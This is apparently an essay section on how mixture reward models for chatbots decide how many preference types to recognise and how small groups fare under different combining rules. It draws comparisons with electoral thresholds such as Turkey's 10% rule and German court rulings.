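Statisticians have also had to decide what N should count in other models with repeated measurements on the same people. Shen and González (2021), in *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models*, point out that software packages differ. The R packages nlme and lme4 and the MIXED procedure in SPSS count every observation, while Monolix, saemix and the NLMIXED procedure in SAS count people. Two analysts could get different BIC scores for the same model and data because they used different programs.

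Shen and González propose a value in between, the effective sample size. This is the number of independent answers that would be as informative as the researcher's correlated answers. If any two answers from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1, their formula, which concerns estimates of a population average, makes 40 such answers equivalent to about eight independent ones. The size floor in the example is then 7.1%, so the 80 people keep their type.

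*The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022) describes another rule, which sets N to the number of people for effects that vary between people and to the number of observations for effects that don't. A type's reward function fits neither description well, because people share it within a type but not across types. So there is no settled choice of N for mixture reward models, and developers who report a BIC score should at least report which N they used.

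### How far to trust the estimate

This rough calculation assumes that a person's choices leave almost no doubt about their type. That is reasonable with 40 comparisons, because the choices of a typical member of the 80 favour the right type by odds of about 1,900 to 1, even after allowing for the group's small share. With 20 comparisons the odds are only about 13 to 1, so the top row of the table is less reliable. The formula does not apply when nothing links one person's comparisons, as in the experiment where Li and colleagues could not recover the types.

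The calculation also holds the majority's reward function fixed. Without its own type, a group would shift the shared reward function slightly toward its preferences, so a separate type would benefit the group less than the formula suggests. If the group disagrees on one comparison in seven, accounting for this shift raises the 5.7% floor to about 6.7% and the 8.2% floor to about 10.5%. The 80 people remain on the same side of each floor as before.

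The derivation of BIC assumes independent observations and a likelihood with a single smooth peak, and mixture models may not meet these conditions. A model with an unnecessary type has no such peak, because if that type's share is zero, its reward function can be anything without changing the fit.

The floor is an average over possible datasets, so the minimum group size in any one dataset can differ from it. *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?* cites a test of clustering methods by Steinley and Brusco in which fit indices, including BIC, gave the correct number of clusters only 42% of the time with a sample of 1,000. A group slightly above the calculated floor could easily fail to get its own type, and a group slightly below it could get one.

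### Minimum class sizes in psychology and medicine

Researchers in psychology and medicine have for decades used a closely related technique, latent class analysis, which sorts people into unobserved classes by their answers to a set of questions. They too must choose the number of classes. Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025) examined 313 such analyses in *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* and called this choice "critical but subjective".

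Among the analyses reviewed, those with larger samples tended to report more classes, with a rank correlation of 0.41. This pattern would appear if the minimum size for a class fell as the sample grew, although larger samples may also contain more varied people. Only 11% of the analyses stated a rule for when to stop adding classes. In one, the researchers stopped when the smallest class contained less than 1% of the sample.

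Some researchers state a minimum class size. *Evaluation and interpretation of latent class modelling strategies to characterise dietary trajectories* sets the minimum at 5% of participants, but allows smaller classes in much larger samples. *Leisure time patterns of children with and without disabilities* uses the same minimum. It has five classes, the smallest with 14.3% of the children, even though BIC was slightly better with six. The researchers judged that the improvement had levelled off and that five classes were easier to interpret.

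The choice of penalty for extra classes can determine whether a real group gets its own class, as it did for the 80 imaginary people. *Identifying dementia risk profiles for targeted interventions* looked for risk profiles among 403 middle-aged Australians. BIC was best with two classes. Sample-size-adjusted BIC, whose penalty per parameter is less than half as large at this sample size, was best with three. The smallest of the three classes contained 46 people, or 11.4%. The researchers kept it, partly because two classes gave only a broad division into high and low risk. The finer division was worth having because their purpose was to target interventions.

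### Small groups in preference data

Simulations of preference data show the same dependence on size. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method for separating genuine disagreement from careless answers and tests it with a minority making up 10% to 50% of the annotators and with 3 to 15 annotators per item. The smaller the minority, the more annotators each item needed before the method could estimate the minority's opinions well. Part of the reason is that many items get no label from a small minority. If the minority makes up 10% of the pool and three randomly chosen people label each item, 73% of the items get no minority label. With 15 people per item, 21% still get none.

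A mixture model can sometimes recover even a minority type. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to data generated from five components with known shares. The estimated shares were close to the true ones for all five components, but less certain for the smaller ones.

Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, found that their system slightly underestimated the smallest group's share when comparisons were scarce. The system helps people choose among complex designs by asking which of two outcomes they prefer. One test used 10,000 simulated designs for a plastics plant and three simulated kinds of stakeholder, or archetypes, with economic, environmental and health priorities and true shares of 40%, 35% and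 25%. The estimated shares settled close to these values after about 20 rounds, but the 25% archetype remained slightly underestimated. A quarter of the population is well above every floor in the table, so a group can be large enough to get its own type and still have less weight than it should.

How the system chose comparisons mattered more. One component ended up with most of the weight when the system ignored the archetypes in choosing comparisons, but all three remained when it chose comparisons that would distinguish the archetypes. Those comparisons raised Δ in the size floor.

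A group also benefits little from having its own type if the reward function for that type is poor. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested this in *SharedRep-RLHF* by labeling each annotator's group in advance, which guaranteed that both groups were recognized. They simulated a majority and a minority, trained a separate reward model for each, and then trained a language model to serve whichever group scored lower, following the MaxMin-RLHF method of Chakraborty and colleagues.

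In the first task, the language model wrote film reviews. The majority wanted short ones, and the minority mainly wanted positive ones. In the second, it solved school maths problems. The majority wanted brief answers, and the minority wanted long, Socratic explanations. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested their own method, in which all groups share features learned from everyone's data and only the weights on those features are specific to each group. The table gives the minority's average score under both methods.

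| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With the true reward functions in place of learned ones, the minority would have scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. On reviews, separate models served the minority worse the smaller it was. The maths results are more erratic, with the minority doing better at 1% than at 5% or 10%, so they don't establish a precise threshold. In another version of the review task, Mukherjee and colleagues estimated that the minority needed a share of about 20% before its results approached the majority's. The experiments used small models and simulated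 preferences, so that figure may not apply to real annotators.

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small, but in maths it did worse than separate models at minority shares of 15% and 20%, where the minority had enough data of its own. The size-floor formula suggests that sharing helps because each new type needs fewer parameters. With the 16 shared features used in the maths experiment, a new type would need about 17 parameters (16 weights and a population share) instead of 101. Setting p = 17 lowers the floor in the earlier example from 5.7% to 1.3%. The developer's choice of architecture therefore partly determines how small a group the developer can recognise.

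### People below the floor

The algorithm still assigns each person in a group below the floor to one of the remaining types. If they all resemble the same larger group, that group outvotes them, as the B group outvoted the 80 at K=2. If they resemble different groups in different respects, the algorithm may scatter them across types depending on which comparisons each person happened to see. A developer who inspected the finished types would then see no sign of the group.

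Average accuracy reflects little of the loss. In the example where the groups disagree on one comparison in seven, merging the 80 people into the majority lowers accuracy for them from 90% to about 79%, but lowers the average by less than one percentage point. Similarly, when Dubey and colleagues gave their system fewer archetypes than the four in the simulated population, overall performance, which weights each archetype by its share, dropped only slightly because the system merged similar archetypes.

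The floor also depends on the number of annotators, not the number of users. If the 1,000 annotators represent 100 million users, the 80 people represent 8 million. The annotators may also be an unrepresentative sample, and Sorgente and colleagues pass on a warning that a class can be rare in such a sample but common in the population. A developer who suspects this can recruit extra people from the group to lift it above the floor, then correct the population shares.

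Small groups can lose out even when a chatbot tries to make up for missing types by asking users what they want. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model. In the model, each user has yes-or-no preferences about several features of an answer, such as the stops on a holiday itinerary. Users belong to one of two clusters with opposite tastes, though individuals deviate from their cluster at random. The system can ask about a feature before answering, but each question burdens the user as much as one wrong guess.

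Suppose that one cluster contains 10% of users and nobody deviates. A system that asks nothing and always caters to the majority gets every feature wrong for the minority, an average of 0.1 errors per feature across all users. One question would reveal the user's cluster and prevent all these errors, but every user would have to answer it. If a question counts as much as an error, asking is therefore worthwhile only with more than ten features. Park and colleagues found that with three or six features, asking is not worthwhile at any level of random deviation. With 30 features, one question is worthwhile if deviations are rare. Without deviations, the break-even share is one divided by the number of features, which sets another kind of minimum group size.

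Park and colleagues conclude that a system maximising average benefit leaves minority users "systematically under-served". The result changes if the system gives extra weight to users who do badly. Using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and a lower burden per question, they found that four questions were best for the average user. The best number rose to nine with a strong aversion to inequality, and to ten with a still stronger one, which meant asking about every kind. In their theoretical model, however, an extreme concern for the worst-off can make it best to ask nothing, because questions burden everyone and some user may still get an answer that is wrong in every respect.

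### The costs of too many types

Lowering the floor until every group has its own type would also harm people, because a reward function learned from fewer people is less accurate. In the example, the 80 people supply 3,200 comparisons and the other 920 supply 36,800. Statistical error shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so the error in the smaller group's reward function would be more than three times as large. If the group differs only slightly from the majority, its members could be better off sharing the majority's reward function, which would be slightly wrong for them but much better estimated.

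Extra types can also represent differences that don't exist. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026) generated data from two groups of equal size and fitted models that looked for consensus rankings. When allowed two groups, the model recovered the 50/50 split exactly. When allowed four, it divided the population into groups of 39.7%, 39.4%, 10.6% and 10.3%, and the fit improved because the additional groups matched random noise. Each of the two small groups had a larger share than the 80 people with preference C, so a minimum size could exclude those people, who do differ from everyone else, and still admit both invented groups.

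The people in an invented type lose the benefit of data from others who share their preferences, and the system may start treating them differently for no reason. A developer might also name the type and describe it as a community.

Researchers sometimes set the boundary of a minority themselves, and where they set it can determine whether the group is large enough to get its own type. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, studied conversations in which people seeking emotional support rated the replies they received. They put users in the majority if more than 60% of their ratings were high, and in the minority otherwise. This cut-off put 18.6% of the conversations in the minority. Both groups rated emotional replies more highly than replies that offered information or advice, and the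 difference was larger in the minority. The distinction may still be useful for predicting satisfaction, as Fu and colleagues intended.

Small types also make individuals easier to identify. People with unusual preferences have the most to gain from a type of their own, but it also exposes them the most. Suppose somebody knows a user's age band and region and learns the user's type, perhaps because the system gives each type noticeably different answers. If one person in 40 matches that age band and region, about 18 of the 700 people with preference A fit the description, but only two of the 80 with preference C do. The type itself may also reveal something sensitive, such as a religious or political view that the user never stated.

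## How the combining rule decides what a type is worth

A developer can learn the preferences of the 80 people in the C group perfectly and still never act on them. Even at K=3, some combining rules give a type that makes up 8% of the population almost no influence on the chatbot's answers, while others give it nearly a veto.

### Five combining rules

Write q for the score a response y gets from a type's reward function, for example the share of the type's members who would approve of it. As before, α is the type's share of the population and the subscript k marks the type. Four of the rules turn the types' scores into one overall score, and the chatbot learns to give the response with the highest:

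$$\text{Population average: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, q_k(y) \qquad\quad \text{Equal weights: } \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(y)$$

$$\text{Worst-off type: } \min_{k}\, q_k(y) \qquad\quad \text{Product: } \prod_{k=1}^{K} q_k(y)$$

The population average counts every person equally. Equal weighting gives each type the same weight whatever its size, so at K=3 one person in the C group has almost nine times the influence of one person in the A group. The worst-off rule, also called max-min because it maximises the minimum score, counts only the type with the lowest score. Under the product rule, halving any type's score halves the product, however few members the type has.

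The fifth rule, routing, sends each user to a model trained on their own type's reward function. Nobody has to compromise, but routing only works where different users can get different answers. A company can give short replies to some people and long ones to others, but it can't route users when it has to write one public policy on what the chatbot will refuse to do.

### The same population under each rule

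Suppose the 1,000 people judge two responses, s and t. Groups A and B prefer s, and group C strongly prefers t.

| Approval | A (700 people) | B (220 people) | C (80 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response s | 80% | 75% | 10% | 73.3% |
| Response t | 65% | 60% | 70% | 64.3% |

At K=2, groups B and C share a type in which 57.7% approve of s and 62.7% approve of t. The next table gives the winner under each rule, with the scores of s and t in that order.

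| Combining rule | K=1 | K=2 | K=3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | s (0.733, 0.643) | s (0.733, 0.643) | s (0.733, 0.643) |
| Equal weights | s (0.733, 0.643) | s (0.688, 0.638) | t (0.550, 0.650) |
| Product | s (0.733, 0.643) | s (0.461, 0.407) | t (0.060, 0.273) |
| Worst-off type | s (0.733, 0.643) | t (0.577, 0.627) | t (0.100, 0.600) |
| Routing | s for everyone | s for A, t for B and C | s for A and B, t for C |

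K doesn't affect the winner under the population average, because averaging within each type and then across types in proportion to their size is the same as averaging over people. Under the other rules, the choice of K can reverse the result. The product rule switches to t when the C group gets its own type, because the group's 10% approval of s then multiplies the whole score for s. The worst-off rule switches earlier, at K=2, where the C group's dislike of s pulls the merged type's approval of s below its approval of t.

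If the chatbot protects the C group by giving t instead of s, 48 more people in that group approve, but 138 fewer people in the other two groups do.

Routing avoids most of this loss. With everyone in the right type at K=3, 781 of the 1,000 people approve of the answer they get, compared with 733 if everyone gets s. At K=2, 748 approve, but fewer of the B group do, because they share a model with the C group and now get t. Routing also depends on recognising each user's type. If the system gave a fraction e of users in every group the wrong response of the two, 781 − 186e people would approve. Routing would then satisfy more people than giving everyone s only if fewer than about 26% of users got the wrong response.

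### When the scores are rewards

The population average does not change with K only because approval rates are simple percentages. An average of reward functions can change with K, even though it counts everybody equally. Suppose 920 people slightly prefer response x to response y, with a reward gap of 0.5, and 80 people strongly prefer y, with a gap of 7. In the pooled data about 57% of choices go to x, so a model with K=1 ranks x first. With a separate type for the 80, the average gap is 0.92 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 7 = −0.10, so y ranks first.

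Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the error from pooling has no upper limit, even in the smallest possible case of two people and two responses. For any algorithm a developer uses on the pooled comparisons, there is a pair of reward functions whose average is arbitrarily far from the algorithm's output, even with unlimited data.

Averaging rewards across types, however, can misrepresent how much people care, because a reward gap measures how consistently someone chooses one response over another. A person who picks y every time may not care much about it. The gap of 7 could come from a firm habit, and the gap of 0.5 from a difficult decision about something important. Approval rates avoid comparing gaps across types, but they discard all information about strength of preference.

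### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues introduced the worst-off rule to language model training in 2024. In their method, MaxMin-RLHF, the developer sets the number of types and expectation-maximisation learns a reward function for each. Then, in each round of training, the algorithm scores the chatbot's current answers under every reward function, finds the type with the lowest average score, and adjusts the chatbot to suit that type. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the original model.

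The main experiments used K=2 and two simulated groups of equal size, so they did not test what happens when K is wrong. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, for three pairs of groups. By the second group's standards, MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60% of the comparisons, while a single reward model won 45% to 46% when the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one in its training data.

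Much of that difference comes from the lopsided data. With equal groups, the single reward model had a win rate of 52% to 54%, so the worst-off rule itself added between two and eight percentage points. With 50 prompts, the smaller gains could be due to chance. The first group did at least as well under MaxMin-RLHF as under the single model with equal groups.

In later work, Mukherjee and colleagues showed experimentally that the method can serve a small minority poorly. They also proved that, in their setting, the type with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly over the possible responses. The algorithm might therefore favor the people who are easiest to please, while a type with sharper preferences gets worse answers despite its higher reward. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that the extra reward models increase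 the computation required.

The worst-off rule also gives an invented type as much influence as a real one. At K=3, s loses because the C group has its own type. If the algorithm created a fourth type from 20 people in the A group, only one of whom happened to approve of t, the lowest approval of t would fall to 5%. The lowest approval of s would still be 10% as long as most of the 20 liked s, so s would win again.

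Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, worried about this sort of domination by one badly placed group, so they used the median group instead of the worst-off one to measure how well a set of opinions represented different political groups. The median is steadier, but in the example it would fail to protect the people the worst-off rule is meant to protect. The median approval rate across the three types is 75% for s and 65% for t, and s would stay ahead whatever the C group thought of either response.

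### Splitting the majority

Giving small groups their own types does not help them if the algorithm also splits the large ones. Under equal weights at K=3, t beats s by 0.65 to 0.55. Now divide the 700 people in the A group into four types that all approve of s and t at the same rates as before. There are six types in total, and the scores become

$$s:\ \frac{4(0.80) + 0.75 + 0.10}{6} = 0.675 \qquad\quad t:\ \frac{4(0.65) + 0.60 + 0.70}{6} = 0.65$$

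So s wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. If the A group had three types, the result would be an exact tie. At K=1,000, each person has their own type, so equal weighting becomes the population average and the C group has the same influence it had at K=1. Under equal weighting, increasing K first helps the small group and then hurts it.

Algorithms are quite likely to split a majority in this way, because splitting a type improves fit more when the type has more members. An algorithm that uses a selection criterion can easily divide 700 people into two or three types with slightly different opinions before it separates out a distinct group of 80.

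Splitting a group into more types changes the result less easily under the product rule, because the A group would need nine like-minded types before s overtook t. Adding exact copies of a type has no effect under the worst-off rule, since repeating a number does not change the minimum.

Voting theorists call a similar problem cloning. Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, and a voting rule is independent of clones if adding a clone does not affect the other candidates' chances. Nicolaus Tideman introduced this criterion in 1987. Borda count, which standard RLHF implicitly follows, fails it.

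Suppose that 60% of people prefer response b to response a, 80% prefer a to c, and 70% prefer b to c. On average, b wins 65% of its comparisons and a wins 60%, so b comes first. Adding two near-copies of c changes the averages to 67.5% for b and 70% for a. Now a comes first, because it beats c more often than b does and c appears three times. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the usual way of fitting a reward model is vulnerable to such near-copies. Their remedy gives a response less weight the more it resembles others in the data. In this example, each version of c would count as a third of a response, which would put b back in first place.

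The clones in voting theory are candidates, whereas the four A types are more like extra voters, because equal weighting gives each type one vote. But there are two similar remedies. The first is to weight each type by its population share. This makes splitting harmless, but it also brings back the population average, which doesn't protect the C group. Weighting the product rule by population share, by raising each type's approval rate to the power of its share, has the same result. The scores are then 0.668 for s and 0.642 for t.

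The second remedy is to make types with similar preferences share a vote, as Procaccia and colleagues do for similar responses. The four A types would have one vote between them, the B and C groups would have one each, and t would win. The developer would have to decide how similar two types must be to share a vote. The A and B groups differ by only five percentage points on both responses, so they would share a vote under a loose standard but not under a strict one. The choice of standard would therefore have much of the influence on the result that the choice of K had before.

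### Polis

Polis, an open-source website, is the best-known system outside research that combines a chosen number of groups with a protective rule. Its users write short statements about a topic and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. Governments have used Polis in public consultations, most prominently in Taiwan.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Polis software forms opinion groups. The software drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements and fills each remaining gap with the average vote on that statement. It then reduces each person's votes to a position on a two-dimensional map. The k-means algorithm divides the map into K clusters, placing each person in the cluster with the nearest centre. The software tries every K from 2 to 5 and keeps the one with the best silhouette. To stop the groups on the screen from changing constantly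 as votes arrive, it adopts a new K only after that K has come out best four times in a row.

Polis therefore always reports at least two groups, even if participants broadly agree, and never more than five. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, acknowledges in its guide *Opinion Groups* that there is "no one 'right way'" to detect groups and that k-means can find only a limited range of patterns. It defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret.

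The groups matter because Polis uses the product rule to look for common ground. For each statement, it estimates the probability that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplies these probabilities. Each estimate is the group's number of agreements plus one, divided by its number of votes plus two, so a group that has not voted on a statement gets an estimate of 50%.

According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the score is meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority. One small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if every other group supports it unanimously. The same guide warns that the score "can vary significantly based on what the chosen opinion groups look like". In the s and t example, Polis would rank s above t as a point of consensus if the B and C groups were together, but t far above s if the C group were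 separate.

Participants in a 2015 consultation about Uber in Taiwan ended up in two groups, one in favour of the company and one against. After moderation and the removal of people who cast few votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The map's first dimension, which reflected attitudes to Uber, accounted for 22% of the variation in votes. The second, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6.2%.

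Two groups look like a reasonable summary of these votes, and the choice of two also helped determine what counted as consensus. The statements with broad support included calls for fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance. Small and colleagues noticed that the strongest opponents of regulation tended to be at the extremes of both camps, so K=2 split them between the two groups. With a group of their own, they might have kept some of those statements from counting as consensus.

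Polis groups have also influenced the training of a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked a sample of American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Polis found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. The researchers ranked the statements by the product score and added them in order, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing rules contained. They then trained a model on these rules. The lowest score on the list was 0.723, which a statement could reach with 85% support in both groups.

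This procedure can easily hide a small group's objections. If 80 of the 386 people in the smaller group had rejected a statement that 97% of everyone else supported, the statement would have scored about 0.75 and made the list. If those 80 had been counted as a third group, it would have scored about 0.01. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the process involved many subjective decisions, and they list them.

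Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support in two large public discussions, including the one about Uber. They measured ambiguity by using simulated readers to estimate how much people would disagree about what each statement implied in particular cases. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This is evidence that a score based on agreement across groups does not favour vague statements that everyone can interpret in their own way.

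### Choosing several responses

A rule that rewards agreement across groups can leave most people without a response they approve of, even when it chooses several responses at once. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, in which a website with three red users and three blue users highlights three comments. The three comments with the highest minimum approval across the two colours all appeal to the same red user and the same blue user. The other four users approve of none of them, although the two remaining red users both approve of another comment, and the two remaining blue users both approve of a different one.

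Revel and colleagues compare this to a website for fans of two rival basketball teams that shows only posts about a player who once played for both. They propose instead to guarantee that whenever a large enough set of people agree on some comment, at least one of them approves of one of the chosen comments. This guarantee covers every such set rather than a fixed list of groups, so it requires no labels.

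Hafid and colleagues compared these approaches on real American discussions about the right to protest, grouping participants by the political labels they gave themselves. On the more controversial questions, choosing the opinions with the most approvals left at least as many people without an opinion they approved of as choosing at random did. The worst-off rule did better. Rules that guarantee proportional representation usually did better still when the selection was small, and they didn't need the political labels. For larger selections, a method that selected only for variety sometimes beat them.

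### Population-proportional alignment

A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time, but it can represent people proportionally across many answers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a way to do this without types or labels. They define a group as everyone who shares a favourite response, and they aim to give each response roughly in proportion to the share of people who like it best. By contrast, if 51% of people prefer one of two responses, standard RLHF learns to give that response every time.

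Pairwise comparisons do not reveal how many people have each favourite, but they do set a limit. People choose their favourite over every alternative, so the group that likes a response best cannot be larger than the percentage of people who choose it in its worst match-up. Write u for this percentage, with a subscript for the response. The method then gives each response with probability

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}, \qquad u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j)$$

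Suppose groups A, B and C favour answers a, b and c respectively, groups A and B both rank c last, and group C prefers b to a. The worst results are 70% for a, 30% for b and 8% for c, which add up to 108%. The chatbot would therefore give answer a 64.8% of the time, b 27.8% and c 7.4%. These are close to the true shares of 70%, 22% and 8%, and nobody had to choose K or sort people into types.

The list of responses now matters much as the list of types did. If response a had two slightly different versions and everyone divided evenly between them, each version's worst result would be 50%. Together they would get 72.5% of the answers, and c's share would fall from 7.4% to 5.8%. The method also uses only favourites, so it would treat a group's second and last choices alike.

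Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, where M is the number of responses. With 20 responses, that limit is 10%. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, their method gave each film at least 49% of its proportional share, but viewers preferred its recommendations to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF. A setting lets the developer trade proportionality against how often viewers prefer the recommendations. When they trained a language model to answer questions about favourite colours, the worst-served group got only about 9% of its share.

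Proportional answers also serve individuals less well than they serve groups. In the example with a, b and c, people in the C group get their favourite response 7.4% of the time, and people in the A group get their least favourite just as often. Across the whole population, people get their favourite about 52% of the time, compared with 70% if the chatbot always gave a and 100% if it could route everyone correctly.

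## Electoral thresholds and quotas as a comparison

Under proportional representation, parties win seats roughly in proportion to their votes, but a party can be too small to win any. Legislators and courts have argued for decades about where that cut-off should be. The 80 people with preference C face a similar one, and those arguments give some idea of what could justify it.

### Legal and natural thresholds

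An electoral threshold is the share of votes a party needs to win seats. Some countries set one by law, often at 5% of the national vote. Districts without a legal threshold still have a natural one, because each has a limited number of seats. If a district elects four members, a party with 3% of the vote has no realistic chance of winning a seat.

Two quotas are useful for estimating the natural threshold. For V votes and S seats,

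$$\text{Hare quota} = \frac{V}{S} \qquad\qquad \text{Droop quota} = \left\lfloor \frac{V}{S+1} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 1,000 votes and four seats, the Hare quota is 250 and the Droop quota is 201. The Hare quota divides the voters equally among the seats. The Droop quota is the smallest number of votes that no more than four parties can reach, since five parties with 201 votes each would need 1,005 voters.

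Suppose the three groups in the population of 1,000 each vote for their own party. The C party's 80 votes amount to a Droop quota if there are at least 12 seats and a Hare quota if there are at least 13. Under some allocation methods, parties can also win seats with less than a full quota. Under the D'Hondt method, which Turkey uses, officials divide each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the highest results win the seats. With ten seats, A wins eight, B wins two and C wins none, because C's 80 is just below the 87.5 that earns A its eighth seat. C would win an eleventh seat if there were one. Another common method gives each party one seat per full Hare quota and the remaining seats to the parties with the largest remainders. Under that method, C would win a seat in a parliament of only six.

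The same 80 voters can win a seat in a parliament of six under one formula but need a parliament of eleven under another. A legal threshold of 10% would exclude them from a parliament of any size. In a parliament of 550 seats, as Turkey had in the 2000s, a group with their share of the vote would lose the 44 seats it would be due in proportion to its votes.

### How the terms correspond

The number of preference types, K, resembles the number of seats in a legislature, because both limit how many groups can be represented separately. The minimum size of a type resembles an electoral threshold. A rule that every type must contain at least 5% of people works like a legal threshold, while the minimum implied by BIC is more like a natural threshold, since it follows from a formula that was not designed to exclude small groups. People whom the algorithm merges into a type that fits them poorly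 resemble voters whose party wins no seats.

A party with 70% of the vote needs about 70% of the seats for proportionate influence, but a type with 70% of the population needs only one reward function, because the model records its population share separately. This is why the 80 can have their own type at K=3, even though a legislature would need 13 seats for them to be sure of a Hare quota.

At K=3, however, the algorithm may instead use the third type to split the A group, leaving B and C together. A quota gives a number of types that would be enough for the 80 to have a claim to a type, no matter how everyone else's preferences are distributed.

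### Turkey's 10% threshold

From 1983, a party in Turkey needed more than 10% of the national vote to enter parliament, until Turkey lowered the threshold to 7% in 2022. The main judgment on the 10% rule is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yumak and Sadak v. Turkey* (2008). Mehmet Yumak and Resul Sadak had stood for the pro-Kurdish party DEHAP in the province of Şırnak in 2002. DEHAP won 46% of the vote there but only 6.2% nationally, so it got no seats. The AKP won two of the province's three seats with 14% of the vote there, and an independent won the third with just under 10%.

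Şırnak had its full number of members of parliament, although about three-quarters of its votes went to candidates who lost. People whose group falls below the size floor are in much the same position, because they have a reward function but other people's choices mostly determined it.

Nationally, 45.3% of the votes, about 14.5 million, had no effect on who sat in parliament. Only two of the 18 parties passed the threshold, and the AKP won 66% of the seats with 34% of the vote. Five parties each received between 5% and 10% of the vote, for a total of 36.5%. If people had voted the same way under a 5% threshold, about 9% of the votes would have gone unrepresented.

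The judges asked whether the threshold had a legitimate aim and was a proportionate means of achieving it. They accepted that its aim of avoiding "excessive and debilitating parliamentary fragmentation", and so making governments more stable, was legitimate. Turkey's government had pointed out that between 1961 and 1980, without a threshold, the country changed government 20 times in 19 years. The applicants replied that two of the four elections held under proportional representation in that period had produced single-party governments, and that coalitions are not always unstable.

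The European Court of Human Rights considered proportionality by comparing Turkey's 10% threshold with those in the rest of Europe. The next highest was Liechtenstein's 8%, a third of the member states used 5%, and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had recommended no more than 3% for well-established democracies. The judges concluded that a 10% threshold "appears excessive" in general, but ruled by 13 votes to four that there was no violation.

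Their main reason was that Turkish parties had found ways around the threshold. Independent candidates were exempt, so a party could run its members as independents and reunite them after the election. A small party could also put its candidates on a larger party's list. DEHAP's successor won 20 seats through independents in 2007, and 13.1% of the vote went unrepresented that year. The judges also gave weight to the economic and political crisis before the 2002 election and to supervision by Turkey's constitutional court, which had struck down an additional 25% threshold within provinces.

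The four dissenting judges objected that the majority had accepted the stability argument without examining it. They also found it contradictory to rely on these stratagems. If small parties get into parliament anyway, the threshold no longer prevents fragmentation and only makes them hide behind independents or larger rivals at election time. A loophole that depends on political deals can also disappear at any moment. The dissent seems right about this, since needing a loophole to make a rule acceptable is a reason to change the rule.

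### Germany's thresholds

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has required stronger evidence. According to the German article *Europawahl*, the court upheld a 5% threshold for German seats in the European Parliament in 1979 because it considered the threshold necessary to keep the chamber from splintering and to secure working majorities. In 2011 it struck the threshold down, holding that the legal and factual conditions of the time did not justify such a serious interference with equal votes and equal chances for parties (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2011).

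The German parliament then passed a 3% threshold, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2014) struck that down too, by five votes to three. Without a threshold, a party could win a seat with about 1% of the vote, so a 3% threshold still made a real difference. Under the judgment, a legislature can justify a threshold by the need to keep an elected body able to function, but not by a purely theoretical risk or the wish to make decisions easier. It has to expect an impairment "with some probability", based on present circumstances or a reliable forecast.

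A threshold can therefore be justified in one parliament but not in another. Germany's national parliament, the Bundestag, has to elect a government and keep supporting it, which takes a stable majority. The European Parliament had no such task, its two largest groups usually cooperated, and members from small national parties could join larger European groups. The Bundestag argued that this was about to change, because European parties would campaign behind rival candidates for president of the European Commission. The judges agreed that a clearer division between government and opposition might justify a threshold one day, but found the development too recent to predict its effects.

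According to the Federal Constitutional Court, no verdict on an electoral threshold is final, and the legislature has to review the rule when the facts behind it change or when it doesn't have the predicted effects. The court checks thresholds strictly because a parliamentary majority that writes electoral law is setting the terms of its own competition, and may be more interested in keeping power than in the common good.

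Justice Müller's dissent argued that the majority had replaced the legislature's reasonable forecast with its own. Without any threshold, seven more German parties would have won seats in 2009. If the European Parliament stopped working properly, a new threshold could take effect only at the next election, so the damage would last for a whole term. This is a serious objection to waiting for proof, but it is much weaker for a reward model, because a developer who finds that K=13 works badly can go back to K=3 without a similar delay.

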